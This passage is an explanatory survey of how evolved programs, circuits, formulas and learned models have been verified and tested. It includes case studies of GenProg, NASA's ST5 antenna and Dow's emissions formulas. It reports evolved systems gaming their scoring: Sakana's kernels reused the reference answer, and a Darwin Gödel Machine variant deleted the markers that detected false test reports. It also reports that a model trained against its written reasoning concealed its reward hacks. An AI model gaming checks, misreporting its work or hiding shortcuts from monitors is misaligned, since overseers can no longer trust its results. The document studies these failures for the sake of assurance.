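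In a related method, Adrian Stoica and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory proposed scoring some candidates on hardware and others in a simulator within the same search. A design can't benefit from stray radio waves in a simulator that has none, or from a simulator's error on a real chip. Neither test exposes a fault that the simulator and the hardware share.

Bird and Layzell compare the fragile circuits to organisms that are well adapted to a narrow, stable habitat. They point out that tighter constraints, meant to make the circuits robust, would also remove whatever advantage the unconventional designs have. An engineer would normally accept that loss in a device that has to work in a hospital or a spacecraft.

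### Patches that passed their tests

A test suite for software can be as unrepresentative as a laboratory bench is for hardware. GenProg, a repair system from the late 2000s, evolved patches for faulty C programs by deleting, copying and replacing statements. It scored each variant based on how many test cases it passed. At least one test exposed the bug, and the others covered behaviour the patch was supposed to preserve. In 2012 its developers reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large, widely used programs.

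Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches. They distinguished plausible patches, which give the right output for every test in the suite, from correct ones, which remove the defect. They also examined two related systems, RSRepair and AE, and built their own, Kali, which could do little except delete code.

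| System | Defects attempted | Reported fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

The test scripts caused the largest drop. For 37 of GenProg's 55 reported repairs, no patch gave the right output even on the tests it had supposedly passed. Some of the scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which usually means it finished normally.

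Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 were each equivalent to a single change that deleted functionality. If a program crashes when it opens a certain kind of image, for example, a patch can stop the crash by deleting the code that reads such images. The patch will pass the test suite if no test opens a valid image of that kind. Qi and colleagues found that some patches removed useful features and others introduced security holes, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data. They had a test case that exposed the fault in every patch they classed as incorrect.

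They then repaired the scripts, added those new tests and reran GenProg on the defects for which it had produced incorrect patches. This time it produced no patches. One likely reason is that its variants seldom included a correct repair. A later system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could have generated only three of those patches. The other likely reason, similar to the problem with Thompson's early attempts, is that most of the programs failed just one test, so there was no partial credit to guide the search towards a repair.

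Partial credit got Layzell's search started, but it also rewarded the radios. GenProg's tests gave almost no partial credit, so its search was close to random. A generous score can guide a search as long as somebody applies a stricter test before accepting the winner.

Some arguments for GenProg hold up. An earlier study had found that programmers could maintain a set of its patches as accurately as human-written ones, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues replied that deletions are naturally easy to maintain, and that the study didn't show whether the programmers had noticed that patches were wrong. But they agreed that a deletion can help a developer locate a bug. They also found that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what the program did, which a repair tool could hardly be expected to reproduce.

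*Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?* (2015), by Claire Le Goues, one of GenProg's creators, and three colleagues, evaluated patches to small student programs with a second set of tests that the repair tools had never used. The tools were unlikely to raise the share of those tests that a program passed, but they produced better patches when the original suite had better coverage. The paper defended the tools on the grounds that novice programmers also wrote fixes that fitted the given tests too closely, and that the tools did no worse than the novices. That comparison is fair for a teaching exercise, but it doesn't justify installing a patch without reviewing it.

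### Language models in the search loop

By 2025, developers were using language models instead of random changes to propose variants. A model writes sensible variants far more often than random editing produces them, but it can also write variants that exploit the scoring program.

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolved kernels, the small programs that do heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. A kernel had to give the same answer as a reference program, and selection favoured the fastest. Sakana reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. Within days, outside programmers found that one of the most impressive kernels was slower than the code it was meant to improve on. The scoring program had run the reference first, so a kernel could pass the correctness check without doing the calculation by returning memory that still held the reference's answer.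 Sakana acknowledged the fault, strengthened its checks and revised its results.

A few months later, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported a subtler case in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system repeatedly rewrote the code of a programming agent and kept a growing collection of the variants. On a benchmark of real software bugs, the agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate experiment, they tried to stop agents from reporting tests that they had never run, using special markers in the agents' logs to detect the false reports. One variant removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, and got a perfect score because the false reports could no longer be detected.

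The researchers caught this because the system kept a readable record of every change. They also ran the evolved programming agent with language models other than the one used in the search, much as one might test a circuit on a second chip, and much of its improvement carried over. Such loopholes are much harder to exploit where every answer can be proved correct, as in some of the mathematical work of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve.

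### An antenna for three small satellites

The evolved design with the best-documented approval is an antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which flew three satellites of about 25 kg each to try out new equipment. Hornby, Globus and colleagues (2006), in *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms*, list the original requirements:

- **Gain:** at least 0 dBic at angles of 40° to 80° from the antenna's axis, in every direction around it. This means a signal no weaker than that of an ideal antenna radiating equally in all directions.
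- **Reflection:** a voltage standing wave ratio below 1.2 when transmitting and below 1.5 when receiving. At those limits, about 0.8% and 4% of the power bounces back at the antenna's input.
- **Size:** a mass under 165 grams, within a cylinder 15.24 cm high and 15.24 cm across.

These requirements applied to any antenna on the mission, so the search did not need its own definition of a good antenna, whereas GenProg's test suites in effect had to define a good patch. NASA had also hired a contractor to design an antenna by conventional methods, and Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008) wrote in *Human-competitive evolved antennas* that they were fortunate to have worked in parallel with a traditional design team.

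Each candidate was a set of instructions for building one bent wire arm, such as "add a wire of this length" or "turn by this angle". The program copied the arm three times to make a four-armed antenna and simulated its radio pattern. It then multiplied three penalties, one for reflection, one for gain below target and one for the number of directions in which the gain fell below the minimum. The program searched for the design with the lowest product.

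The best antenna met the requirements and was going through flight-qualification tests when the mission changed. NASA had planned an orbit reaching about 35,000 km. Carlisle, Webb and Slavin wrote before the launch that managers had re-planned the mission for its own Pegasus XL rocket and an elliptical polar orbit no higher than about 4,500 km. The satellites now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic within 40° of the antenna's axis. The finished design had passed verification against the original requirements, but it was unusable for the new mission because its four identical arms cancel each other's signals along that axis.

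The team changed the type of antenna as well as the fitness function. They switched to a single arm and ruled out branching wires, which they had found hard to make accurately. Because the satellites would spin about 40 times a minute, they replaced the count of weak directions with a penalty for uneven gain around the axis. At the most important angles, they set a target of 2 dBic, although the requirement was 0, and made the penalty rise three times as fast once the gain dropped below the minimum. This left some room for differences between the simulated antenna and a real one. The new design was ready in less than a month.

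Up to this point every score had come from a simulator, so the search could have favored designs that scored well only because of the simulator's errors. Engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center provided independent evidence by measuring the antenna in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves, and confirmed that it met the revised requirements. According to the magazine Tech Briefs, the team designed and tested two new prototypes after the change, and NASA approved one of them.

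The antenna then had to pass the same tests as every other part. Carlisle and Webb's *Space Technology 5* describes full qualification and acceptance tests for all components, followed by tests of each assembled satellite for vibration, shock, electromagnetic interference, and heat and cold in a vacuum. The fitness function covered none of these, so a wire shape with an excellent radio pattern could still have snapped at launch.

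The satellites launched on 22 March 2006 and completed their three-month mission. Each carried an evolved antenna on one side and the contractor's spiral design on the other. Carlisle and Webb report that the team used the evolved antennas extensively and that they "performed very well", but give no measurements of their gain in orbit. The firmest figures come from a mock-up on the ground, where efficiency was 38% with two conventional antennas, 80% with one of each kind, and 93% with two evolved ones. The contractor had shaped the spiral's beam for the orbit originally planned, so these figures are better evidence about this mission than about evolved and conventional antennas in general.

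An antenna is also unusually easy to approve because it has no memory and makes no decisions. Engineers can therefore measure its gain in enough directions to be confident about the directions in between. Evolved programs seldom allow this kind of testing, for the same reason that rule bases do not.

### Formulas that had to pass an audit

The Dow Chemical Company used evolved formulas for much longer. Engineers at chemical plants often cannot measure an important quantity quickly enough, so they estimate it from temperatures, pressures and flows, using a formula called an inferential sensor. Dow began developing these formulas by genetic programming in 1997, and selected them for simplicity as well as accuracy. A short formula is less able than a long one to fit the random errors in old plant data, and engineers can read it and object if it makes no sense.

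One pair of evolved formulas estimated emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases, from two gas turbines. Stefanov, Chiang and colleagues explain in *Successful Industrial Application of Robust Inferential Sensors for NOx Emissions Monitoring* that Dow considered the formulas in 2004 as a cheaper replacement for a vendor's system. Dow also tried a standard linear method, but the formulas produced by genetic programming proved better. The US Environmental Protection Agency required the system to keep working if some of its inputs failed, so the engineers provided backups for those inputs.

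The law also required regular accuracy audits, in which testers compare a monitoring system's figures with those of a reference method. The relative accuracy is the average difference plus an allowance for scatter, divided by the average reference value. If the reference averages 20 parts per million, the system's figures average 0.8 too high and the allowance is 0.5, the result is 1.3 / 20, or 6.5%. If the result is below 7.5%, the next audit is due in a year, the longest interval allowed.

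Chemical Processing's *Consider Robust Inferential Sensors* (2014) reports that over ten years the formulas met this standard in every audit but one, which led to a six-month interval. They kept passing after mechanics rebuilt both turbines in 2008, with no change to the formulas' structure. The article was written by current and former Dow staff, who had an interest in the method, but the audits compared the formulas with new measurements that the search had not used, and a regulator had set the pass mark.

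Installed formulas still need maintenance. Chemical Processing recommends refitting the constants every quarter, or whenever the estimates start to worsen, and developing a new model after a major change such as a redesigned unit. It puts the limit of reliable use at roughly 20% to 25% beyond the range of the original data. It also estimates that at least 30% of inferential sensors in use have to work 20% outside that range, because plants change their products, controls and equipment.

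For a distillation column, Dow added a warning for such cases. Three evolved formulas with different inputs each estimated the concentration of propylene once a minute, while the laboratory instrument gave a reading every ten minutes. The system used the average of the three estimates and monitored how far they disagreed. If a thermometer drifted, only the formulas that used it would go wrong, and the growing disagreement would alert the operators. If all three formulas had been fitted to the same chance pattern in the old data, they would be wrong without disagreeing, and only the laboratory reading would reveal the error.

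## How were evolved programs proved safe, and how was evolution used to find faults?

In *Genetic Programming with Guaranteed Constraints*, Colin Johnson of the University of Kent wrote that people often distrusted evolved programs because nothing guaranteed that they would work outside the cases used in the search. A proof could guarantee this, but a search may produce thousands of candidates, far too many to prove by hand. Researchers therefore tried to build automatic proof into the search.

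### A coffee machine scored by a model checker

A model checker, like the ones NASA used on the Remote Agent, checks whether a property holds in every reachable state. But a yes-or-no result gives a search no partial credit for programs that come closer to satisfying the property. GenProg's search was close to random because it lacked partial credit.

In *Genetic Programming with Fitness based on Model Checking* (2007), Colin Johnson solved this by splitting the specification into many statements and counting how many held. His example was a coffee machine's controller, represented as a diagram of states with links between them. Some of its eight statements were intermediate steps towards others. One required that the machine *can* reset after serving coffee, and the next that it *must*. A machine with one link from coffee to reset and another that keeps it serving coffee forever would get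 credit for the first statement but not the second.

Another statement prohibited coffee unless somebody had inserted a coin. A machine that never served coffee would satisfy this condition, so the statement also required that the machine be able to reach the coffee state.

The search began with a diagram containing a single state labelled "start". In each generation it made 20 altered copies of the diagram, always adding a link and sometimes a state, and kept the copy that satisfied the most statements. Johnson built the diagrams up gradually because a large random one has so many routes that "X must always be followed by Y" almost never holds.

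In 25 of 30 runs, the search satisfied all eight statements, after an average of 6.5 generations. The other five runs satisfied seven. A machine that sold coffee for one coin and tea for two was much harder to evolve. None of 30 runs satisfied all 17 of its statements, although seven runs satisfied 16. Counting satisfied statements treats them all as equally important, so a machine that satisfies 16 of 17 might still give away free drinks.

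### Evolving a lock for two processes

Katz and Peled (2014), in *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking*, also gave partial credit within each property. Their model checker often distinguished four levels:

1. No run of the program satisfies the property.
2. Some runs satisfy it and others do not.
3. A run can fail only by avoiding a successful path over and over, for ever.
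4. Every run satisfies it.

They also ranked the properties, so a program had to meet the safety requirement before it got any credit for eventually letting a process do its work. A small penalty for length discouraged useless code.

Their main test was mutual exclusion, the problem of keeping two processes from being in a critical section at the same time. The critical section was fixed, and the search had to find the code that each process runs before and after it. Each search started with 150 random programs and ran for up to 2,000 rounds. In each round it picked five programs, made 150 mutants of them, and kept five of the 155.

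Many runs first reached a program that could not deadlock but could leave one process waiting for ever. In one case, a mutation then added a line that recorded which process had just finished. Nothing read this record yet, so the line slightly lowered the score, but it could survive because the search favoured high scores without always taking the highest. A later mutation made the waiting process check the record. The resulting program, which resembled Dekker's classic algorithm, satisfied every property.

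Katz and Peled then allowed the two processes to run slightly different code, and the search found an algorithm arguably simpler than Peterson's algorithm, another classic. Each process has its own flag, and the two share a turn bit. To enter, process 0 raises its flag to 1, sets the turn bit to 0, and waits until process 1's flag equals the turn bit. Process 1 raises its flag to 1, sets the turn bit to 1, and waits until process 0's flag differs from the turn bit. Each process lowers its flag to 0 when it leaves.

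| Who wants to enter | Flags of 0 and 1 | Turn bit | Process 0 | Process 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only process 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | Enters | – |
| Only process 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | – | Enters |
| Both, and process 0 set the turn bit last | 1, 1 | 0 | Waits | Enters |
| Both, and process 1 set the turn bit last | 1, 1 | 1 | Enters | Waits |

The model checker also checked the states between these cases, such as when a process has raised its flag but not yet set the turn bit. The proof assumes that the computer compares two shared bits in one indivisible step. On a processor that reads them one after the other, engineers would have to check the algorithm again.

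The proof also covers only the case of two processes. No algorithm can decide whether every program meant to work with any number of processes is correct. For these programs, Katz and Peled checked many specific numbers of processes and reused the cases that earlier candidates had failed as tests for later ones. They regarded passing these checks as strong evidence that a program was correct, but not as a guarantee.

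For short programs without loops, a solver replaced the model checker and looked for an input on which the program gives a wrong answer. One task was to average two whole numbers, rounding down, without overflow. The table shows three programs from that search, worked through for numbers stored in eight bits, which can hold at most 255.

| Program | Average of 200 and 100 | Average of 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
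| Add, then halve | 22 (wrong) | 4 |
| Halve each, then add | 150 | 3 (wrong) |
| Take the bits the numbers share, then add half of the bits that differ | 150 | 4 |

The first program fails because 300 does not fit in eight bits and wraps round to 44. The solver refuted this program with a pair of large inputs and the second with a pair of odd inputs. It then proved the third correct for every input of the chosen width. Krawiec, Błądek and Swan (2017) later built a method called *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming* around such counterexamples.

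### Which changes need a new proof?

These programs stopped changing once the search ended. Diana Gordon of the US Navy's artificial intelligence research centre wanted agents that could keep adapting in the field without losing their guarantees. Her paper *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000) takes its name from Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human. She defines an Asimovian agent as one that can check reasonably efficiently, after it adapts, whether properties chosen by its users still hold. A computer cannot check "do no harm" directly, so users have to state a specific property, such as "never delete a user's file".

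Gordon's main example has two rovers and a lander on another planet. The far rover collects samples and hands them to the second rover, which carries them to the lander. Each has a plan made of states, with edges that show which actions lead from one state to another. She considered two kinds of property:

- **Invariance:** something never happens. For example, the second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting to Earth.
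- **Response:** a trigger always leads to a response eventually. For example, if the far rover delivers, the lander will at some point receive.

A learning operator is a type of change to a plan, such as deleting an edge. Gordon called an operator *o* safe for a property *P* if every plan *S* that has the property still has it after the change:

if *S* ⊨ *P*, then *o*(*S*) ⊨ *P*

where ⊨ means "satisfies". A plan satisfies a property when every sequence of actions it permits does so. Deleting an edge can only remove sequences, and those that remain satisfied the property already. If the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander drops "transmit" from its plan, nobody needs to check the plan again. Adding an edge may permit a new sequence, such as one in which the second rover delivers during a transmission.

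| Change to a single plan | Invariance | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an edge or an action | Safe | Safe |
| Move an action to another existing edge from the same state | Safe | Recheck |
| Add an edge | Recheck | Recheck |

Moving an action between existing edges makes nothing new reachable, so anything that could not happen before still cannot. But the plan may now loop forever without reaching the required response. If each agent adapts its own plan, the "safe" entry in this row no longer applies, because a change that is harmless in one plan can open a new route through the combined plan. Deletion is still safe in that case.

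Deletion has a different weakness, because a plan that permits no actions satisfies every property. For example, a coffee machine that never serves anyone meets the requirement not to serve customers who haven't paid. Gordon noted that the agent must also check that its plan is still useful.

She devised very short checks for some risky changes, such as adding one new action to an existing edge. For an invariance property, the program only has to check that the new action is not forbidden. For a response property, it rejects the change if the new action is a trigger, or if the edge previously supplied the response and the new action does not.

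Gordon timed these checks on random plans for three agents with 45 states each, which gives 91,125 combined states. The figures are averages over 30 runs.

| Property | Full check | Short check | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | 0.205 s | 0.000002 s | about 100,000 times |
| Response | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s | about 480 million times |

The last figure overstates the advantage of the short check, because the full check listed every error, an average of 12,553 per run, and ran a further search for each one. In another experiment with plans of the same size, where the changes happened to cause no errors, the full check for response properties took 0.77 seconds.

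The short check for responses also raised false alarms. It gave the wrong verdict a third of the time for plans with 25 states per agent and half the time for plans with 45, although it never approved a change that broke the property. Gordon argued that an agent could use the time saved to try a long series of other changes. This works if one of those changes is good enough, but after a breakdown the agent may need a change that the check wrongly rejects.

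### A formula that fails between its data points

Evolved formulas, such as those Dow used to estimate emissions, have no states for a model checker to search, but they can still give badly wrong results between the points where engineers took measurements. As an example with invented numbers, suppose engineers measure the flow through a valve at four openings, *x*, and a search compares two formulas, 2*x* and 2*x* + 0.01/(*x* − 2.5).

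| Opening *x* | Measured flow | 2*x* | 2*x* + 0.01/(*x* − 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 1.993 |
| 2 | 3.98 | 4.00 | 3.980 |
| 3 | 6.02 | 6.00 | 6.020 |
| 4 | 8.01 | 8.00 | 8.007 |

The second formula fits better at every point, so the search selects it. But at an opening of 2.5 it divides by zero, and at 2.501 it gives a flow of about 15 instead of 5. Evolutionary searches commonly use "protected" division, which returns a fixed number when the divisor is zero. This prevents a crash at 2.5 but does not correct the flow at 2.501.

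In *Improving Symbolic Regression with Interval Arithmetic and Linear Scaling*, Keijzer (2003) removed formulas that might divide by zero by using interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If *x* can be anything from 1 to 4, then *x* − 2.5 lies between −1.5 and 1.5. That range includes zero, so the program discards any formula that divides by *x* − 2.5, without testing any values of *x*. It keeps a formula that divides by 2*x*, which ranges from 2 to 8. Keijzer reported that this check, together with rescaling each formula's output to fit the data, greatly improved the formulas' predictions and reliability.

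Interval arithmetic can also reject a harmless formula. For 1/(1 + *x* × *x*) with *x* between −2 and 2, the method treats the two *x*'s as if they could differ, so it gives their product a range of −4 to 4 and the divisor a range of −3 to 5, which includes 0. The divisor is actually always at least 1, because a number times itself is never negative. Pennachin, Looks and de Vasconcelos (2010) switched to affine arithmetic, which keeps track of quantities that vary together. They also discarded formulas whose estimated outputs were too far from the range in the data.

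Some commercial tools check whole programs in a similar way. Menzies and Pecheur describe PolySpace Verifier, which works out the possible ranges of a program's variables without running it. It marks code green if the code is free of certain errors, such as division by zero, red if the code is sure to cause one, and orange if the analysis is inconclusive. Engineers may have to read many orange warnings that turn out to be false.

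A range check proves only that a formula behaves tolerably within the declared range, not that it is accurate. The check no longer applies if the plant starts operating outside that range, but repeating it for a wider range takes almost no time, so operators could repeat it before every change in operation.

### Evolving the faults instead of the program

All these proofs require a property that someone can state in logic, and a program or model simple enough to analyse. A vehicle controller running in a detailed simulator often meets neither requirement. In *Test and evaluation by genetic algorithms* (1993), Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong kept the controller fixed and evolved the faults it had to handle.

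A genetic algorithm chose combinations of faults to test an autonomous vehicle's controller in a simulator. The algorithm looked for the smallest set of faults that made the vehicle perform badly and the largest set that the controller could tolerate without much loss of performance.

A hypothetical underwater vehicle with five possible faults shows what developers can learn from each search. A string of five bits could encode which faults occur. For example, 10100 would mean that the first and third occur, which might be a stuck depth sensor and a weak thruster. In the first search, the score rises with the damage to the mission and falls with each extra fault. If the search returns 10100 and neither fault does harm alone, developers know that the controller can cope with either fault but not both, and might add a second depth sensor. In the second search, the score rises with each fault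 as long as the mission succeeds. If that search returns 01111, the depth sensor deserves the most attention. A computer could list all 32 combinations of five faults, but a search becomes worthwhile when each fault can also vary in timing and severity.

In a separate US Navy project, Davies, McMaster and Stark wanted to test Pilot's Associate, a group of cooperating expert systems meant to advise fighter pilots in combat (*The Use of Genetic Algorithms for Flight Test and Evaluation*, 1994). They knew of no rigorous method for testing such a system in flight, and the number of possible situations was practically infinite.

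Their trial problem was to find an enemy aircraft's most dangerous route towards a friendly escort fighter. Each candidate was a series of values for thrust, roll, pitch and yaw at successive moments. The first score measured only distance, so the search produced high-scoring routes that went below the ground. They then took realistic limits on speed and other quantities from a reference manual, and added points for a good position during the final approach.

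The routes became more realistic, but in the time available the search never found the best attacking position. Most of its progress was in getting the enemy to approach the fighter at all, which testers already knew was necessary. Davies and colleagues concluded that testers should be able to fix the parts of a scenario that are not in question, and that the program should reject impossible cases before they enter the population. They also recommended saving the population whenever scores change sharply, because a search for the worst case can miss smaller weaknesses that matter just as much. Their experiments tested the search method and did not reveal any faults in Pilot's Associate itself.

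Katz and Peled later found a fault this way in the α-core protocol, which coordinates groups of processes in distributed systems and was already in practical use. They evolved arrangements of processes, scoring each one higher the closer it came to breaking the protocol, until one broke it. They then evolved a correction to the protocol, which changed the condition in a single line of code. The corrected version passed the model checker on the arrangements they had collected, but this could not show that it worked on all the others.

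### Searching for crashes in driving software

Developers of self-driving cars face the same problem on a larger scale, because serious failures are rare. If a car crashes in one of every million simulated drives, random testing takes about a million drives on average to find one crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes a search for the most likely failures according to a probabilistic model of the car's surroundings. A crash that requires a single pedestrian to hesitate is more useful to developers than one that requires three pedestrians to leap into the road at once, because it is more likely to happen.

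These searches find real faults. One genetic search put several self-driving cars into the same simulated traffic and found 123 violations in Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. The violations came from eight categories of bug, so there were far fewer things to fix than violations. In another project, researchers retrained a learned driving controller on traffic violations found by a search, and the new version committed fewer of them. Developers then need new scenarios to test the retrained controller.

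A guided search that finds no faults is hard to interpret. If developers choose 1,000 drives at random from realistic traffic and none ends in a crash, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such drives would. A guided search does not support such an estimate, because it does not pick situations as often as they occur on the road. The search may have found no crash because the car is safe, or because the search got stuck, as the Navy's did. Developers can check by seeding the software with known faults and counting how many the search finds.

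There is also no settled way to combine the different kinds of evidence. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that the many test methods remain fragmented, while companies have strong economic reasons to look for evidence that their cars are as safe as human drivers.

### A circuit that had to do the same job

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, also uses language models to propose variants. An evaluator scores each new program, and only top-ranked programs that are also correct return to the population, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists simplifying circuits for hardware accelerators, chips that speed up AI calculations, among AlphaEvolve's uses. Before engineers could adopt its proposed circuit change, the change had to pass functional correctness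 checks, which establish that the new circuit still does the job of the old one.

Such a change is unusually easy to check because the existing circuit is a complete specification, giving the right output for every input. Two eight-bit inputs have 65,536 combinations, so a computer can compare the circuits on all of them. Two 64-bit inputs have about 3.4 × 10³⁸, too many to test, but a solver can search for an input on which the circuits differ, much as Katz and Peled's solver did for the averaging programs. If it proves that no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent.

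A circuit written from scratch has no earlier version to compare it with. *Verilog-Evolve* (2026) describes a system that evolves designs in the circuit-description language Verilog. The system scores each design by simulation and gives partial credit for fewer or less severe failures. The score covers only the simulated cases.

Even a full proof that the two circuits are equivalent cannot reveal a mistake they share. If the old circuit rounds a certain sum incorrectly, the new one must do the same to pass.

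## Which of these methods work on a learned model?

Whether engineers can use a method on a learned model depends largely on whether the method requires the system's logic in readable form or only its outputs. A solver can compare two circuits only because it can read both. The specialists who judged MYCIN never saw its rules, and they could have judged a neural network's prescriptions in the same way.

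### What each method requires

| Method | What it requires | Does a large neural network provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule checking, as in ONCOCIN and COVER | Readable parts with fixed meanings | No |
| Model checking, as on the Remote Agent | A compact model of the system's states | Rarely, though the software around the network may |
| Blinded comparison, as with MYCIN | Inputs, outputs and competent judges | Yes, if there are such judges |
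| Search for failures, as with evolved fault scenarios | Inputs, outputs and a score for how bad each result is | Yes |
| Independent output check, as on the Remote Agent's plans | Outputs and a condition that a program can compute | Yes, if there is such a condition |

*A Survey on AI Assurance* (2021) notes that expert systems researchers mostly looked for generic methods, while more recent work often deals with one kind of AI in one field. Methods that need only a system's inputs and outputs are still generic.

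Rule checking can detect few problems in a neural network. A network computes one set of outputs for each input, so it has no pair of rules that could conflict. It also returns an answer for inputs unlike anything in its training data, so gaps in its knowledge do not show up as missing answers. A solver can check the written instructions a company gives a language model, but this does not show that the model will follow them.

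Engineers can try to translate a network into rules and check those instead. *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) raises the main difficulty, which is how far a verified translation can replace the original. Suppose the extracted rules match a network on 9,900 of 10,000 test cases. A checker might prove that the rules never recommend two incompatible actions, but the proof does not cover the network's output in the 100 cases where it differed from the rules. Those may well be the unusual cases that worried the engineers. They could use the rules instead of the network if they can accept any loss of accuracy.

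Model checking is difficult for learned models because they can have so many states. In many networks, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total on if it is positive (the unit is "on") or outputs zero if it is not ("off"). Thirty such units have up to 2^30, or about a billion, combinations of on and off. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, and researchers have proved properties of small networks this way, but language models are far too large. Stating the property to be proved can be even harder. An engineer can write "never open the bypass during a shutdown" in logic, but nobody has a formula for which camera images contain a pedestrian.

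The method works better on the conventional software around a network. An analyst can let the network's part of the model return any output, then check every consequence. If a train's doors stay locked at speed whatever the camera network outputs, engineers can rely on that property without any evidence about the network. They cannot prove this way that the train will stop at the right place, because that depends on the network's output being correct.

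Blinded comparison is easy to apply to a learned model, but its results depend on the judges. The meningitis specialists often disagreed even about short prescriptions in a standard format. With a language model's full answers, the fluent prose might also reveal to judges that a model wrote them and make wrong answers more convincing.

### Five criteria for programs that learn

Menzies and Pecheur proposed five criteria for checking any program that learns, whether it produces a decision tree, a formula or a neural network.

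**External validity** is how well a program performs on data it did not learn from. One decision tree's predictions of the effort software projects would take had a correlation of 0.82 with the actual effort in its training data, but under 0.25 on data from another project. The standard test is ten-way cross-validation, in which developers divide the data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Cross-validation might not have revealed the drop, because all ten parts would have come from the original data.

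Training a large language model ten times would cost too much, so developers usually set aside a fixed set of test questions. They must make sure the questions and answers were not in the training text, much of which comes from the public internet.

**Learning rate** is how quickly performance improves with more examples. Menzies and Pecheur trained a program on a twentieth of a data set, then two twentieths, and so on, testing it each time on the rest. Of six data sets, two were too small, two were about large enough, and two had far more data than the program needed. In another of their examples, an aircraft's left wing flaps freeze and the controller has to adapt fast enough to save the plane. Most current models do not learn in service, so developers mainly use learning rate to estimate how much more training would help.

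**Detection of unfamiliar data** means noticing when an input is unlike the training data. In a flight simulator experiment, a detector treated most data from one kind of failure as familiar, but much of the data from another fell well outside the familiar range. When data is unfamiliar, the system could hand control to the pilot or, in a critical situation, trigger the ejector seat.

Developers now measure both the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector catches and the share of familiar ones that it flags. Suppose one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of familiar inputs. In a million inputs, it raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. For language models, "unfamiliar" is also hard to define, since almost every long request is new word for word.

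**Stability** means that repeated training produces the same result. Menzies and Pecheur cite an experiment in which researchers ran two methods of estimating software costs ten times each. The neural network usually reached the same conclusion, while genetic programming could give a different answer on each run. Developers can train several copies of a small network from different starting weights and count how often they disagree. With a large model, rewording a question and comparing the answers takes less computation than retraining it. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, warn that small changes to a model's input may change its output chaotically. Disagreement is a useful warning, but several copies may agree on a wrong answer.

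**Readability** is whether a person can follow what the program has learned. A decision tree learned from 506 records of Boston housing had so many branches that it was practically unreadable. Another program reduced the same data to two conditions, on the number of rooms and the ratio of pupils to teachers in local schools. These conditions selected 38 records, 97% of which were in the top price class, compared with 29% of all records. The program's output is short partly because it leaves out the other 468 records. Neural networks have no standard measure of readability, but researchers can test an explanation by counting how often people can use it to predict the network's output.

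### Rule traces and written reasoning

An expert system can explain an answer by listing the rules that produced it. If the cooling program recommends a shutdown, its trace contains the rule used to infer a blocked line and the rule used to recommend the shutdown. The inference engine records each rule as it fires, so a complete trace includes every rule that affected the answer, but it does not show whether those rules are true.

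Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, influences the answer because the model uses it as input for the words that follow. But the model also performs calculations that never appear in the text, and the text may leave out something that affected the answer. Compton and Jansen made a similar complaint about human experts, who justified their decisions instead of reporting how they had reached them.

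Written reasoning is still valuable evidence. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers used one language model to check another's reasoning for signs of cheating on programming tasks. They found this could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, even when the monitor was the weaker model.

A training accident at Google made this evidence less reliable. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. These shortcuts, or reward hacks, earn a good score without doing the task properly. During training, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

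Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), adds that this was a small run and not part of any production model. Features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. Anyone who judged the model by its wording would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change in wording.

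In *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), the recommended way to weigh evidence is to compare how likely it would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Google's figures show how much weaker the evidence became. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 20% of its solutions, and its reasoning never mentions one when it has not taken one. If the reasoning mentions no shortcut, the chance that the model took one anyway is

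(0.2 × *s*) / (0.2 × *s* + 0.8)

where *s* is the share of shortcuts that go unmentioned. With *s* at 11.2%, the chance is about 2.7%. With *s* at 36.4%, it is about 8.3%, so the same clean page of reasoning conceals a shortcut three times as often.

Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Companies can find this policy hard to follow. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic made a similar mistake in about 8% of training episodes for its model Claude Mythos Preview.

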